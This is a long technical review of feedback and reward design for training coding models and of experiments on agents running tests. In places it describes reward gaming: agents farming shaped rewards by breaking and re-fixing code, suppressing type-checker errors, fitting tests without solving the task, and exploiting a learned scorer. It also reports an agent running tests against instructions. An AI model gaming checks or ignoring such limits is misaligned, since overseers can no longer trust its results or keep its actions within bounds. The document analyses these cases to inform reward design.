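All the arithmetic so far keeps p fixed. It applies to a finished model attempting a task, where a check at every step can only reduce the number of tries. Training aims to raise p, and the saving from intermediate checks is harder to determine there. A model that passes or fails after 50 steps gets no direct information about which step was responsible, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. With enough attempts, however, the model may be able to work this out by comparison, because steps that appear mostly in failed attempts are probably bad. Several theorems address how many attempts are enough, and their results differ greatly.

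Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide an attempt of H steps into m equal segments and give the learner feedback at the end of each. When m is 1, the learner gets feedback only once, at the end of the attempt, and when m is H, it gets feedback at every step. Each step has a hidden reward of at most r_max. They measure regret, which is the total reward the learner misses while learning, compared with the best possible way of acting.

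In one version of the problem, the feedback on a segment is a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The chance of a thumbs up rises with the segment's total reward x along an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The regret of their algorithm then contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. With 100 steps and an r_max of 0.5, which are the values in their simulations, the factor is about 72 billion for a single verdict, 148 for five segments and 3.5 for twenty.

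The reason is the S-shaped curve that relates reward to the chance of a thumbs up. Compare an attempt with a total reward of 10 with a slightly worse one of 9. The first gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time and the second 99.988%, so a learner would need tens of thousands of attempts to see any difference. If each attempt is divided into ten equal segments that are rated separately, the segments are worth 1 and 0.9, and they get a thumbs up 73% and 71% of the time. That difference is easier to detect, and each attempt provides ten ratings instead of one.

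In the other version, the learner receives each segment's total reward as a number with random noise added. The number of segments hardly matters in this case. More segments give the learner more numbers, but each number covers fewer steps, and the learner only needs to know which complete attempts are good. Du and colleagues show that these effects cancel out, apart from logarithmic terms.

In this model, frequent feedback and partial credit can substitute for each other. A learner that gets a graded score at the end gains little from scores along the way, so only one that gets a bare thumbs up or down needs frequent feedback. The factor of 72 billion does not apply to test suites. A thumbs up in this model is a noisy opinion, and learning becomes difficult when those opinions are nearly always the same. A test suite gives the same program the same verdict each time, barring flaky tests,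 and a program with one bad step can fail outright. The closest equivalent in coding is a set of exercises so hard that every attempt fails or so easy that every attempt passes, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from either.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that gathers its own experience and receives one number per attempt, the sum of the hidden rewards for its steps. They find that it can learn efficiently under certain conditions. The main one, coverability, requires one fixed distribution over situations and actions that represents whatever any candidate strategy might encounter. No strategy may reach a given situation and action more than C times as often as they occur in that distribution. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to C and to H cubed, where H is the number of steps per attempt. This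 is about H times the number in the corresponding guarantee for a learner that receives every step's reward. The theorem also assumes that the learner's family of functions can describe the true rewards and their long-run consequences, and it does not account for computation time.

The same paper constructs problems with d unknown quantities in which learning from the outcome alone is impractical, even though an attempt has only two steps. The number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² for a learner that sees the reward for each step, but exponentially in d for one that sees only the sum.

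A simplified example shows how adding up rewards can destroy information. Suppose the first step earns x, which measures how well the learner's choice matches a hidden direction and is negative unless the match is close. The second step earns 0 if x is positive and −x if x is negative. A learner that sees the two rewards separately learns x every time and can use it to move towards the hidden direction. A learner that sees only the sum gets 0 for every choice that isn't already close. In a space with many dimensions, almost no choices are close, so it has to guess with no feedback until it happens to find one.

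This is consistent with the positive result, because coverability fails in problems of this kind. A strategy has too many possible choices for any pool of experience of reasonable size to represent them all.

### Learning from attempts that already exist

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask the same question about a learner that has a fixed set of past attempts and cannot make new ones. Their method estimates a reward for each kind of step so that the rewards add up, as nearly as possible, to the recorded totals. Any algorithm that needs step-by-step rewards can then be run on the data using these estimates. The error this adds is proportional to H^(3/2), where H is the number of steps, and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Learning without step rewards is therefore harder by at most a polynomial factor in H, meaning a fixed power of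 H rather than an exponential.

The data must cover the individual steps that a good strategy would take, but they need not include a complete attempt that takes all of them. Suppose that whoever produced the data flipped a coin at each of 50 steps to go left or right, and that going left every time is best. An attempt with 50 lefts turns up about once in 10^15, so the data will not include one. But about half of the attempts go left at any given step. If the value of going left at each step doesn't depend on what happened before, ordinary regression on the attempts' total scores can estimate it for all 50 steps, so the learner can discover that going left every time is best even though no attempt in the data did so.

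Code that has to pass a final check doesn't fit this picture well. If one wrong step ruins a program, a correct step 17 doesn't help unless the first 16 were also correct. The theorem then applies only if the description of each situation includes whether every step so far was correct. In the coin-flipping data, the situation "all correct up to step 50" occurs about once in 10^15 attempts, so the advantage disappears. The problem is most severe for language models, because the situation in which a model picks its next token is the entire text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that at the level of tokens their condition essentially amounts to coverage of whole attempts.

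Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, builds a theory on the pessimistic case. In Emadi's model, each later stage of a process weakens the traces of earlier ones by a factor η between 0 and 1, so the information an outcome carries about a step fades exponentially with the distance between them. The 50-step task behaves similarly. At p = 0.95, a model that has done the first 49 steps correctly will succeed 95% of the time, while one that has done only the first step correctly will succeed 8% of the time, barely more often than one that hasn't started. The check at the end is therefore a much better guide to whether the work was sound at step 49 than at step 1.

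Beyond a certain distance, which Emadi calls the critical horizon, the number of samples needed to judge a step from outcomes grows exponentially. In simplified form, the horizon is ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η), where n is the number of samples and Δ² is the strength of the original signal. For example, a semiconductor factory has 50 stages and tests 10,000 finished wafers. With η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2, the horizon is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. With η = 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages, so testing finished wafers is enough. Doubling the number of wafers at η = 0.85 adds only about four stages. Whether the factory needs an earlier inspection therefore depends heavily on η, which it can estimate from its records. For a coding model, it is much less clear what η would be, or whether a single number could describe it.

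Emadi argues that the equivalence Jia and colleagues prove does not apply here, because the coverage it requires gets exponentially harder to obtain as the process gets longer. Emadi accepts their mathematics but disagrees about which case is typical. Emadi also shows that when inspections are necessary and every stage blurs the signal equally, the inspections should be evenly spaced, like the check after every ten steps in the first table. Finally, Emadi warns that training that adds up rewards for individual steps can produce work that is nearly all correct but still fails. A process of 100 steps, each with 99% accuracy, gets 99 of them right on average but gets all of them right only 37% of the time.

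### Why pretraining may supply the coverage

The positive theorems require coverage, which for a language model means that good solutions already appear among the attempts it learns from. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, may provide these solutions. This is an inference, because none of these papers proves anything about pretraining on code.

In the 50-step task, when p is 0.80, only about one in 700 groups of 100 attempts contains a success for GRPO to learn from, and the computation spent on the other groups is wasted. When p is 0.95, 99.97% of groups contain one. If pretraining on millions of existing programs raises p from 0.80 to 0.95, a check at the end becomes sufficient for training. Each round of training then raises p further and makes successes more common.

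This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model at the same problem tend to fail for the same reason. Emadi shows that if the results of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, a group of attempts is never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, however large the group is. With a correlation of 0.05, a hundred attempts are worth fewer than twenty independent ones.

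If the inference is right, it explains why training can teach a model to solve a programming exercise but not to recover a random password from its hash, although both tasks have excellent final checks. Existing text contains many programs similar to the one the exercise requires, but nothing that makes one guess at the password better than another. The inference would also mean that a final check is enough only for tasks within reach of what the model has already learned. To write a program unlike any that people have published, the model might still need guidance along the way.

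Some of that guidance can come from the final check. Jia and colleagues consider a learner that can go back to any point in an attempt and continue from there. Suppose 20 of 100 continuations of a half-written program pass the check, and 60 of 100 pass after the model adds one more function. Researchers call this increase of 40 percentage points in the chance of success the advantage of that step. They prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best strategy as rewarding the outcome, whichever model writes the continuations. Rewarding each step by the chance of success after it, here 60%, can lead to a worse strategy.

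A developer can therefore use a final check to score every step without a compiler, a linter or a human grader. This requires extra computation, and scoring one function this way took 200 complete attempts and 200 test runs. Software suits the method in one respect, because copying a half-written program and continuing from the copy takes almost no effort.

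## Training on partial credit compared with pass or fail

Theorems about coverage suggest that a model can learn from one verdict per attempt if some of its attempts succeed. But on a hard problem, every attempt may fail and get the same score of 0. When the final check is a set of tests, the developer can instead give partial credit by rewarding each program for its pass rate, the share of tests it passes. If partial credit made training much more effective, that would support the view that dense feedback makes coding tractable, at least in one sense of "dense".

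### How GRPO turns scores into advantages

In its simplest form, described earlier, GRPO subtracts the mean score of a group of attempts, often 10 or 16, from each attempt's own score. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of each token in a program. Suppose that four programs pass 0, 3, 6 and 9 of a problem's 10 tests. A pass-or-fail reward gives all four a score of 0, so the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is instead the fraction of tests passed, the scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.335.

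| Tests passed | Pass-or-fail reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.34 |

Dividing by the standard deviation hides how far apart the programs' scores are. Four programs that pass 86, 87, 88 and 89 tests out of 100 get the same advantages as the first group. A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), skips the division and compares each program's score with the average of the others. It gives advantages of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in the first group, but only −0.02, −0.007, 0.007 and 0.02 in the second.

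Both methods treat the program with 9 passes as the best one to imitate, but it may not be the closest to a correct program. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give an example in which a program receives a grid of whole numbers and must return, for each cell, the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid together and then divided by each cell. It passed 84% of the tests, but on large grids the product becomes enormous and the program runs out of time. Another attempt took a sounder approach but contained a logical error, and it passed fewer tests. The first program gets the higher pass-rate reward, even though it needs a different method and the second needs only a small correction.

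### Pass rate against pass or fail in three models

To test whether this matters in practice, Li and colleagues trained models in pairs of runs that differed only in the reward. They used three freely downloadable models with 4 or 7 billion parameters, and trained all three with GRPO and one with RLOO as well. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem, or about 786,000 programs in total. The problems were programming puzzles in Python, 3,521 for training and 403 for testing.

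The table gives the results on the test problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs does.

| Model and method | Pass@1, pass or fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass or fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
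| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit did better in only one of the eight comparisons, by 0.3 points, and did worse in all four pass@16 comparisons, by about two points. These gaps are small. In the first row, the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward solved 15 test problems that the partial-credit model missed, and missed 8 that the partial-credit model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The consistent gap in pass@16 is weak evidence that partial credit slightly narrows the range of problems a model can solve in many tries, but the firmer finding is that it made little difference.

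The first model also learned to solve nearly the same problems under both rewards. On the training set, the two versions agreed on 97% of problems. Both solved 2,650 and neither solved 774. Of the other 97, one version solved 52 and the other solved 45. On the test set, they agreed on 94%.

Partial credit sped up early GRPO training for this model, but its clear lead over pass-or-fail rewards faded as training went on. The lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the differences between partly correct programs while fully correct ones are still rare.

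They also tried two refinements. One gave harder tests more weight and reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and pass or fail for the rest, to keep the pass rate's early lead and avoid its later harm. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly the same as using pass or fail throughout.

### Why the extra signal did not help

Li and colleagues found that many programs passed some tests but not others, so partial credit differed meaningfully from pass or fail. Among groups whose programs did not all get the same score, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47% of the programs in them were partly correct. Since the pass rate gave the model plenty of information, the researchers examined what the model was learning from it.

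They took the model early in training and selected 392 problems where none of its 16 programs was fully correct. For each problem they obtained a correct program from a stronger model. They then made one small GRPO update with the pass-rate reward, and the probability of the correct program hardly rose. It rose noticeably when they added a reworded version of that program to the group, with a reward of 1.

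That comparison is somewhat lopsided, because training on a reworded copy of a program makes the original more likely. A model can also make progress towards another correct solution without making the original more likely. But the near-zero result for the pass rate fits the finding that its early lead didn't last.

Within a group, some programs pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled out. To find out why, Li and colleagues had a language model compare each faulty program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to correct and easy to repair, and as harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, was too slow, or fitted the tests without solving the problem. The group contained both kinds in 318 of the 392 problems, and in 36.5% of those, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring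 helpful one.

The pass rate is therefore a poor guide, though not a useless one, since the best helpful program scored at least as high in the other 63.5%. The 36.5% figure was fairly stable, ranging from 29% to 37% when the researchers changed the instructions and the judging model. With the original judge, 57% of the 392 problems had both a harmful program that training made more likely and a helpful one that it made less likely, but this fell to between 22% and 27% with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

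### Correcting for easy tests

A second group of researchers had more success with partial credit. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree that the plain pass rate can do harm, and attribute this to the large number of easy tests. They measured how often Qwen3-8B, before any further training, passed each test in TACO, a collection of programming problems, and called a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. In 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy.

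In one example, a problem has 100 easy tests and one hard test. In the group, 95% of programs pass each easy test and 20% pass the hard one. A program that passes 90 easy tests and the hard one has a pass rate of 90.1%, below the group's mean of 94.3%. It therefore gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely even though it passed the test that most programs failed. Giving the hard test more weight may not be enough. With a weight of 0.67 for the hard test and 0.15 for each easy one, the program scores 14.17, still below the group's mean of 14.38.

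Their method, VeRPO, therefore also divides each test's weight by the number of similar tests:

weight of test j = exp(−αρ_j) / (N_j + δ)

N_j = sum over all tests k of exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_k)² / 2σ²)

Here ρ_j is the share of the group's programs that pass test j. α, which the researchers set to 2, controls how much hard tests count. N_j is roughly the number of tests about as hard as test j, and σ determines how similar two tests must be to count together. δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. A program's partial credit is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

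In the example, N_j is about 100 for each easy test and 1 for the hard one. The weight of each easy test falls to 0.0015, while the hard test's weight stays at 0.67. The program now scores 0.81 against a mean of 0.28, so training makes it more likely. A program that passes the same 90 easy tests but fails the hard one gets a slightly negative advantage.

VeRPO adds this to a second advantage, based on whether the last program passes every test:

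total advantage = final advantage + β × partial-credit advantage

The researchers set β to 1. The final reward is 0.95^T for a success after T attempts, which slightly favours solving a problem sooner.

The weights don't separate hard tests from faulty ones. If a test requires a detail that the problem never mentions, as OpenAI found some tests did in its audits, few programs will pass it, and the formula will give extra credit to those that do.

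Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 problems with an average of 104 tests each. When the model wrote one program per problem, VeRPO beat GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward by an average of 1.26 points across six benchmarks. When the model could write up to four programs per problem and got the test results after each, the average gain rose to 3.12 points and reached 8.83 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

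They then removed or replaced parts of the method. The table gives pass@1 on the two sets of competition problems for the version with up to four attempts.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v6 | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, standard GRPO | 30.50% | 31.61% |
| VeRPO's final reward alone | 30.64% | 34.68% |
| Plain pass rate alone | 29.64% | 29.41% |
| Extra weight for hard tests alone | 30.28% | 35.23% |
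| VeRPO's partial credit alone | 31.14% | 37.62% |
| Plain pass rate and final reward | 32.00% | 35.75% |
| Extra weight for hard tests and final reward | 30.57% | 35.11% |
| VeRPO's partial credit and final reward | 33.07% | 40.44% |

Partial credit accounts for 5.8 of the 8.83 points that VeRPO gains over standard GRPO on Codeforces. Without it, VeRPO still reaches 34.68%, about three points above GRPO, because of other differences such as the preference for early success. Adding the plain pass rate to the same final reward gains only 1.1 points, so most of the benefit of partial credit depends on the correction for easy tests.

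Partial credit also made more of the training data usable. With a pass-or-fail reward, all the attempts at a problem got the same score in 60% to 70% of groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. VeRPO kept that share below 25% for most of training. Calculating the weights took a tenth of a second per update, less than 0.02% of the training time.

### How far the two experiments agree

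The two papers are consistent with each other. Both found that the plain pass rate, used alone, does not reliably improve on pass or fail, and that giving hard tests extra weight does not reliably fix this. Li and colleagues did not try VeRPO's correction for the number of easy tests, and they never rewarded partial and complete success at the same time, only one after the other in a two-stage run.

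The settings also differ. Li and colleagues had the model write one program per problem, and in that setting VeRPO's average gain was only 1.26 points. Its large gains came when the model could revise its program after seeing test results. Wang and colleagues report only pass@1, so it is unclear whether VeRPO avoids the small loss on pass@16 that Li and colleagues found. Training Li and colleagues' three models with VeRPO's reward and measuring both pass@1 and pass@16 would test this directly.

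The pass-or-fail results are at least as informative about the larger dispute over coding as the VeRPO results. With up to four attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 22.73% of the Codeforces problems before this training. Standard pass-or-fail training raised that to 31.61%, VeRPO's final reward alone raised it to 34.68%, and adding partial credit raised it to 40.44%. Pass-or-fail rewards alone therefore produced substantial learning. Well-designed partial credit increased the gain from VeRPO's final reward by about half on Codeforces, the benchmark where it helped most. Wei's account already allows for graded scores. The added gain gives little support to the claim that early error reports are essential, because partial credit in both experiments came from running the tests on complete programs.

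### Rewards for progress during the work

A developer can also reward an agent before it finishes, for example each time it removes a compiler error. But the agent may collect these rewards without doing the task. If it gets a point for every error it removes and loses nothing for adding one, it can keep earning points by breaking and repairing the same line.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known failures of this kind to rewards that lacked a particular form. In the safe form, the developer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which assigns a number to every state of the work. The extra reward for moving from one state to another is

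extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. Let Φ be minus the number of errors and let γ be 1. The agent then gets 1 for removing an error and −1 for adding one, so breaking and repairing a line earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which strategy is best. Their paper also proves a converse, that any other kind of extra reward may change the best strategy unless one knows more about the task.

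For a task that ends, the guarantee holds only if the total extra reward is the same for every attempt. The intermediate terms cancel out over a whole attempt, so this total is Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). Developers can keep it the same by setting the potential Φ of any finished program to zero. If they don't, an agent facing a function with five errors can earn 5 points by deleting the function, while passing the final tests might earn only 1.

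The same cancellation limits what potential-based rewards can do for GRPO. If every attempt at a problem earns the same total extra reward, subtracting the group's mean removes it. These rewards can help only a learner that credits individual steps, because they bring some of the reward forward to the steps that earned it.

Zhang applies this idea to compilers and language servers. The potential is

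Φ = −w_D × D + w_S × S + w_A × A

where D is the number of reported errors, S measures from 0 to 1 whether an edit is safe to apply, and A measures from 0 to 1 how confidently the tool has located the code the agent wants to change. The three w's are weights. In one example, an agent renames a function, which cuts the errors from 5 to 2, raises S from 0 to 1 and raises A from 0.70 to 0.94. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024, or 1.924. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies when a tool reports a failure, such as a conflict between edits. Zhang notes that this penalty falls outside the guarantee and may change which strategy is best.

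Zhang proves that the reward is never negative when no tool fails and none of the three measures gets worse. The paper shows how one could turn compiler feedback into a reward, but it reports no training run, so it leaves open whether training on that reward produces a better coding model.

An agent can also reduce the number of reported errors without improving the program. In Python, the comment "# type: ignore" makes a type checker skip a line. Adding it to the last line of the median function would hide the error about returning text instead of a number. Under Zhang's formula, D would fall by one and the agent would earn 0.5, but the function would still return text. A final test would catch this, but it would deter the agent only if the reward for passing outweighed whatever the agent could earn by hiding errors.

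Masud and colleagues recommend against adding such scores to the test result, because a high score on the small checks could then make up for a failed program. They prefer to use the tests as a filter. In Posterior-GRPO, one system they describe, a model earns credit for good reasoning only if its program passes the tests.

### Scores for single lines and tokens

Compilers and tests don't directly measure whether a half-written program is correct so far, so some researchers train a second model, called a process reward model, to estimate this line by line. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) creates training examples for such a model by changing lines of existing programs. Some changes introduce a fault and others only rewrite the line, and automatic checks determine which versions still work. The resulting model scores the program up to each point, and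 the last segment gets the highest reward.

*RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with line-by-line scores clearly beat training on outcomes alone, especially on complex tasks. But the outcome rewards came from a trained model, which learned partly from another model's rankings of programs by quality, so the result is weaker evidence about how line-by-line scores compare with running a good set of tests.

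Trained scorers also make mistakes that running the code would avoid. Bruches and colleagues built one that reads a new unit test and predicts, without running it, whether the test suite will still compile and run, whether the test will exercise more of the program, and whether it will catch more faults planted on purpose. Its F1 score averaged 0.69, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. That might be good enough to choose which tests to run first, but a model in training can learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared VeRPO with a reward from a trained scorer of 7 billion parameters. When the model was allowed several attempts, training with the scorer collapsed after about 190 updates, while both methods that ran the code remained stable.

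Another approach uses ordinary tools to trace problems to the tokens that caused them. Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, penalise the tokens that break a grammar rule or trigger a linter warning. Unit tests are the most informative check, but a failed test doesn't show which tokens are responsible, so they spread its result evenly over all the code, as GRPO does.

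Their training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the MBPP exercises from 46.0% to 65.3%. They compared it only with the same model before training, so the gain may come mainly from the test results, and they acknowledge that isolating that effect would take further experiments. In a second experiment, the model wrote programs for robots. Before training, 77 of its 80 programs stopped with a Python error and none completed the task. After training, 11 had Python errors, but only 14 completed the task. Another 28 included a command that was impossible to carry out in the simulated world, and 27 ran without doing what the instructions required. As with the type checker of Mündler and colleagues, removing early errors mostly exposed later ones.

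### Training on the text of error messages

All these methods reduce feedback to numbers before the model learns from it, which discards much of what a failure report contains. In a report reproduced by Hübotter and colleagues for the puzzle about dividing squares, a program returned 6 when the correct answer was 22.875, and 14 when it was 25.83. Each wrong answer was the height of the lowest bottom edge in the input. A programmer who noticed this would suspect that the search for the dividing line never moved from its starting point, whereas a pass rate would show only that the program had failed these tests.

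Their method uses such a report to change the probability of individual tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* also trains on records of what happened when a program ran. It reports a large advantage over GRPO on LiveCodeBench, with both methods starting from Qwen3-8B. It uses each problem's public tests for training feedback and its private tests for evaluation.

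Jolfaei and colleagues object that methods like Hübotter and colleagues' take a lot of computation and work well only with very large models. The results with Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, suggest that the second objection is overstated.

These results are the best evidence from training that richer feedback can help more than a pass or fail result. They support giving the model diagnostic information, but they provide little evidence about whether more frequent feedback helps. The error messages come from running a complete program, so the model receives them no earlier than it would receive a pass or fail.

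## Error messages and test runs while a model works

After training, a model receives error messages and test results only as observations. Suppose an agent receives a bug report about the shop's median function, which returns text instead of a number. The model sends a search command for the function's name, and the program around it runs the search and returns the result. The model then changes a line and runs a test. The result is either a short notice that the test passed or several lines giving the expected value, the actual value and the place where the test stopped. The model then edits again or submits the work as finished. Everything it has read stays in its context, the limited amount of text it can process at once, so a long test report leaves less room for the code.

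An agent that runs ten tests and then solves the problem might have solved it without them. To find out, researchers can remove the messages it gets, replace each one with a message from an unrelated task, or reduce each one to pass or fail. Removing the messages is simplest, but it also gives the agent less reason to try again. An irrelevant message still prompts a second try, so it removes only the information. A bare pass or fail also keeps the verdict, so comparing it with the full message shows what the diagnostic content adds. The largest recent experiment removed test runs altogether, which measures the value of the whole feedback loop rather than the wording of the messages.

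### Repairing bugs without running the code

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 published records of agents working on SWE-bench problems and found that the agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per problem. The average ranged from 2 for one agent with GPT-5.2 to almost 19 for another with Claude Sonnet 4. Tests passed more often late in an attempt than early on, which the researchers take as a sign that agents' understanding improves. Some of that rise would happen anyway, because a test that reproduces a bug should fail before the fix and pass after it.

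They then ran three agents on 200 problems, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from the related SWE-bench Lite. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model.

In the prohibited condition, the instructions told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers did not install the project's required libraries. The agent could still search and read files, make unlimited edits and run one-line Python commands. In the unrestricted condition, it could run anything. Of the three conditions in between, one allowed a single test run, one allowed three, and one only reminded the agent that runs have a cost. The five conditions produced 3,000 attempts in total, all checked with the benchmark's own tests.

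| Agent and problem set | Prohibited | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

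Claude Code and Codex solved an average of 1.25 percentage points more problems when they could execute code freely. Across their 400 pairs of attempts, the agents solved 21 problems only with execution and 16 only without it. If the pairs are independent, a rough 95% range for the benefit runs from −2 to +4 points, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers' formal tests established that the two conditions were equivalent to within five points in only one of the six comparisons.

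Despite the ban, Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per problem, and about 0.4 of those runs gave it a usable result, compared with about 5 per problem when it was free to run them. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified half with the software itself blocking the test commands. Claude Code solved 63% of the problems, against 67% without restrictions. The gap is slightly wider than before, but still small for an agent that has lost its main source of feedback.

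Memory is harder to rule out. A model that remembers the published fix doesn't need to run anything, and OpenAI's audit found that GPT-5.2 drew on a project's later release notes. Lin and colleagues point out that the patches from the two conditions were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, so the agents weren't simply reciting. They also note that Qwen's training data ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared. This is weak evidence against memory, because the benchmark consists of old fixes from public projects, which a model could have read before the benchmark existed. OpenCode also solved so few problems that a difference between the conditions would have been hard to detect.

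The savings were much clearer than the losses, at least for Claude Code. Without execution, it used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about nine minutes per problem instead of 17 to 21. Codex used 1% to 14% fewer tokens and took nearly as long as before. A company that skips test runs also doesn't have to maintain a working installation of every project for its agents.

OpenCode did best with a budget of one test run. The researchers say this is because, without a limit, test output filled its context and it often submitted nothing. On the Lite problems, it produced a patch in 74 of 100 attempts with the budget and in 50 without a limit. But the researchers' own counts of test runs fit this explanation poorly. OpenCode exceeded the budget, launching about 13 test runs per Lite problem, compared with 11 when it had no limit. Claude Code also launched about six on a budget of one. The budget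 columns of the table therefore show the effect of telling a model to limit its test runs more than the effect of scarce feedback.

### Why the test runs changed so little

In the problems that Claude Code solved both with and without running code, it edited a correct file 97% of the time with execution and 98% without. When it could run code, it ran tests or scripts before its first edit in 55% of these problems. Early runs can help an agent find a fault, but only 80 of Claude Code's 164 produced anything that pointed to the faulty code, such as a file path or a line number. The others ended in missing-module errors or general messages that all tests had passed. Bug reports in this benchmark usually contain enough information for a strong model to find the right file by reading.

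Running the code can also expose a bad fix. Claude Code changed its code after a test run in 67.5% of problems, and Codex did so in 31%. But more than half of the two agents' attempts consisted of a single edit, whether or not they could run tests, and when that edit was right, a test could only confirm it.

When the edit was wrong, the tests the agents ran often passed anyway. Lin and colleagues looked at failed problems on which the agent had run tests after editing, and found that at least one of those runs had passed in 81% of Claude Code's cases and in all of Codex's. That criterion is easy to meet, since the passing run may have been an old test unrelated to the bug. Still, an agent that misreads a bug report will build the misreading into its own tests, as in the case of the cancelled orders, and running those tests more often won't reveal it.

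OpenCode failed differently. It ran tests after editing in only about half of its failures, and at least one run passed in only 11% of that half. It often got accurate feedback that its edits hadn't worked, but couldn't use it to produce a working fix.

Test runs did not appear to help Claude Code with larger repairs, though these might be expected to benefit more from testing along the way. On the 13 Verified problems where the official fix changed four or more separate places, it solved six without test runs and three with them. Thirteen problems are far too few to show that running tests does harm.

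An accurate result helps only if the agent acts on it. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified with the official fix already in place. The right response was to leave the program alone, though the agents could change tests and documentation. They made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Many never tried to reproduce the bug, and some edited the code even after finding that it worked.

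Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 65.0% of cases without that instruction and 65.5% with it, while GPT-5.4 mini fell from 60.5% to 47.5%. When the agents were told to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or stop if there was nothing to fix, the rates rose to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. The agents could learn the same thing from a test run under either instruction, but they made better use of it when stopping counted as success.

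That instruction also made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to leave faulty code alone. When Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the official fix with a faulty one, the model wrongly made no changes in 77% of cases with the plain bug report and in 94% with the new instruction.

They also tried removing both the working installation and the project's change history. Correct inaction then fell from 65.0% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, which suggests that some agents use what they can observe. However, the most recent entry in the history was the fix itself, so an agent could have learned that the bug was gone without running anything. Because both were removed at once, it is unclear how much the test runs contributed.

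### Reasoning about the code before testing it

If agents' tests pass too easily, better tests should help more than additional runs. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DeskCheck, an agent named after the old practice of tracing a program by hand at one's desk. It first reads the code, then picks chains of function calls that might lead to the bug, chooses an input for each, and reasons through what every step would do. After writing a fix, it traces the fix the same way and checks it against each requirement in the bug report. It waits until after these checks to list inputs with their expected outputs, turn them into tests and run them.

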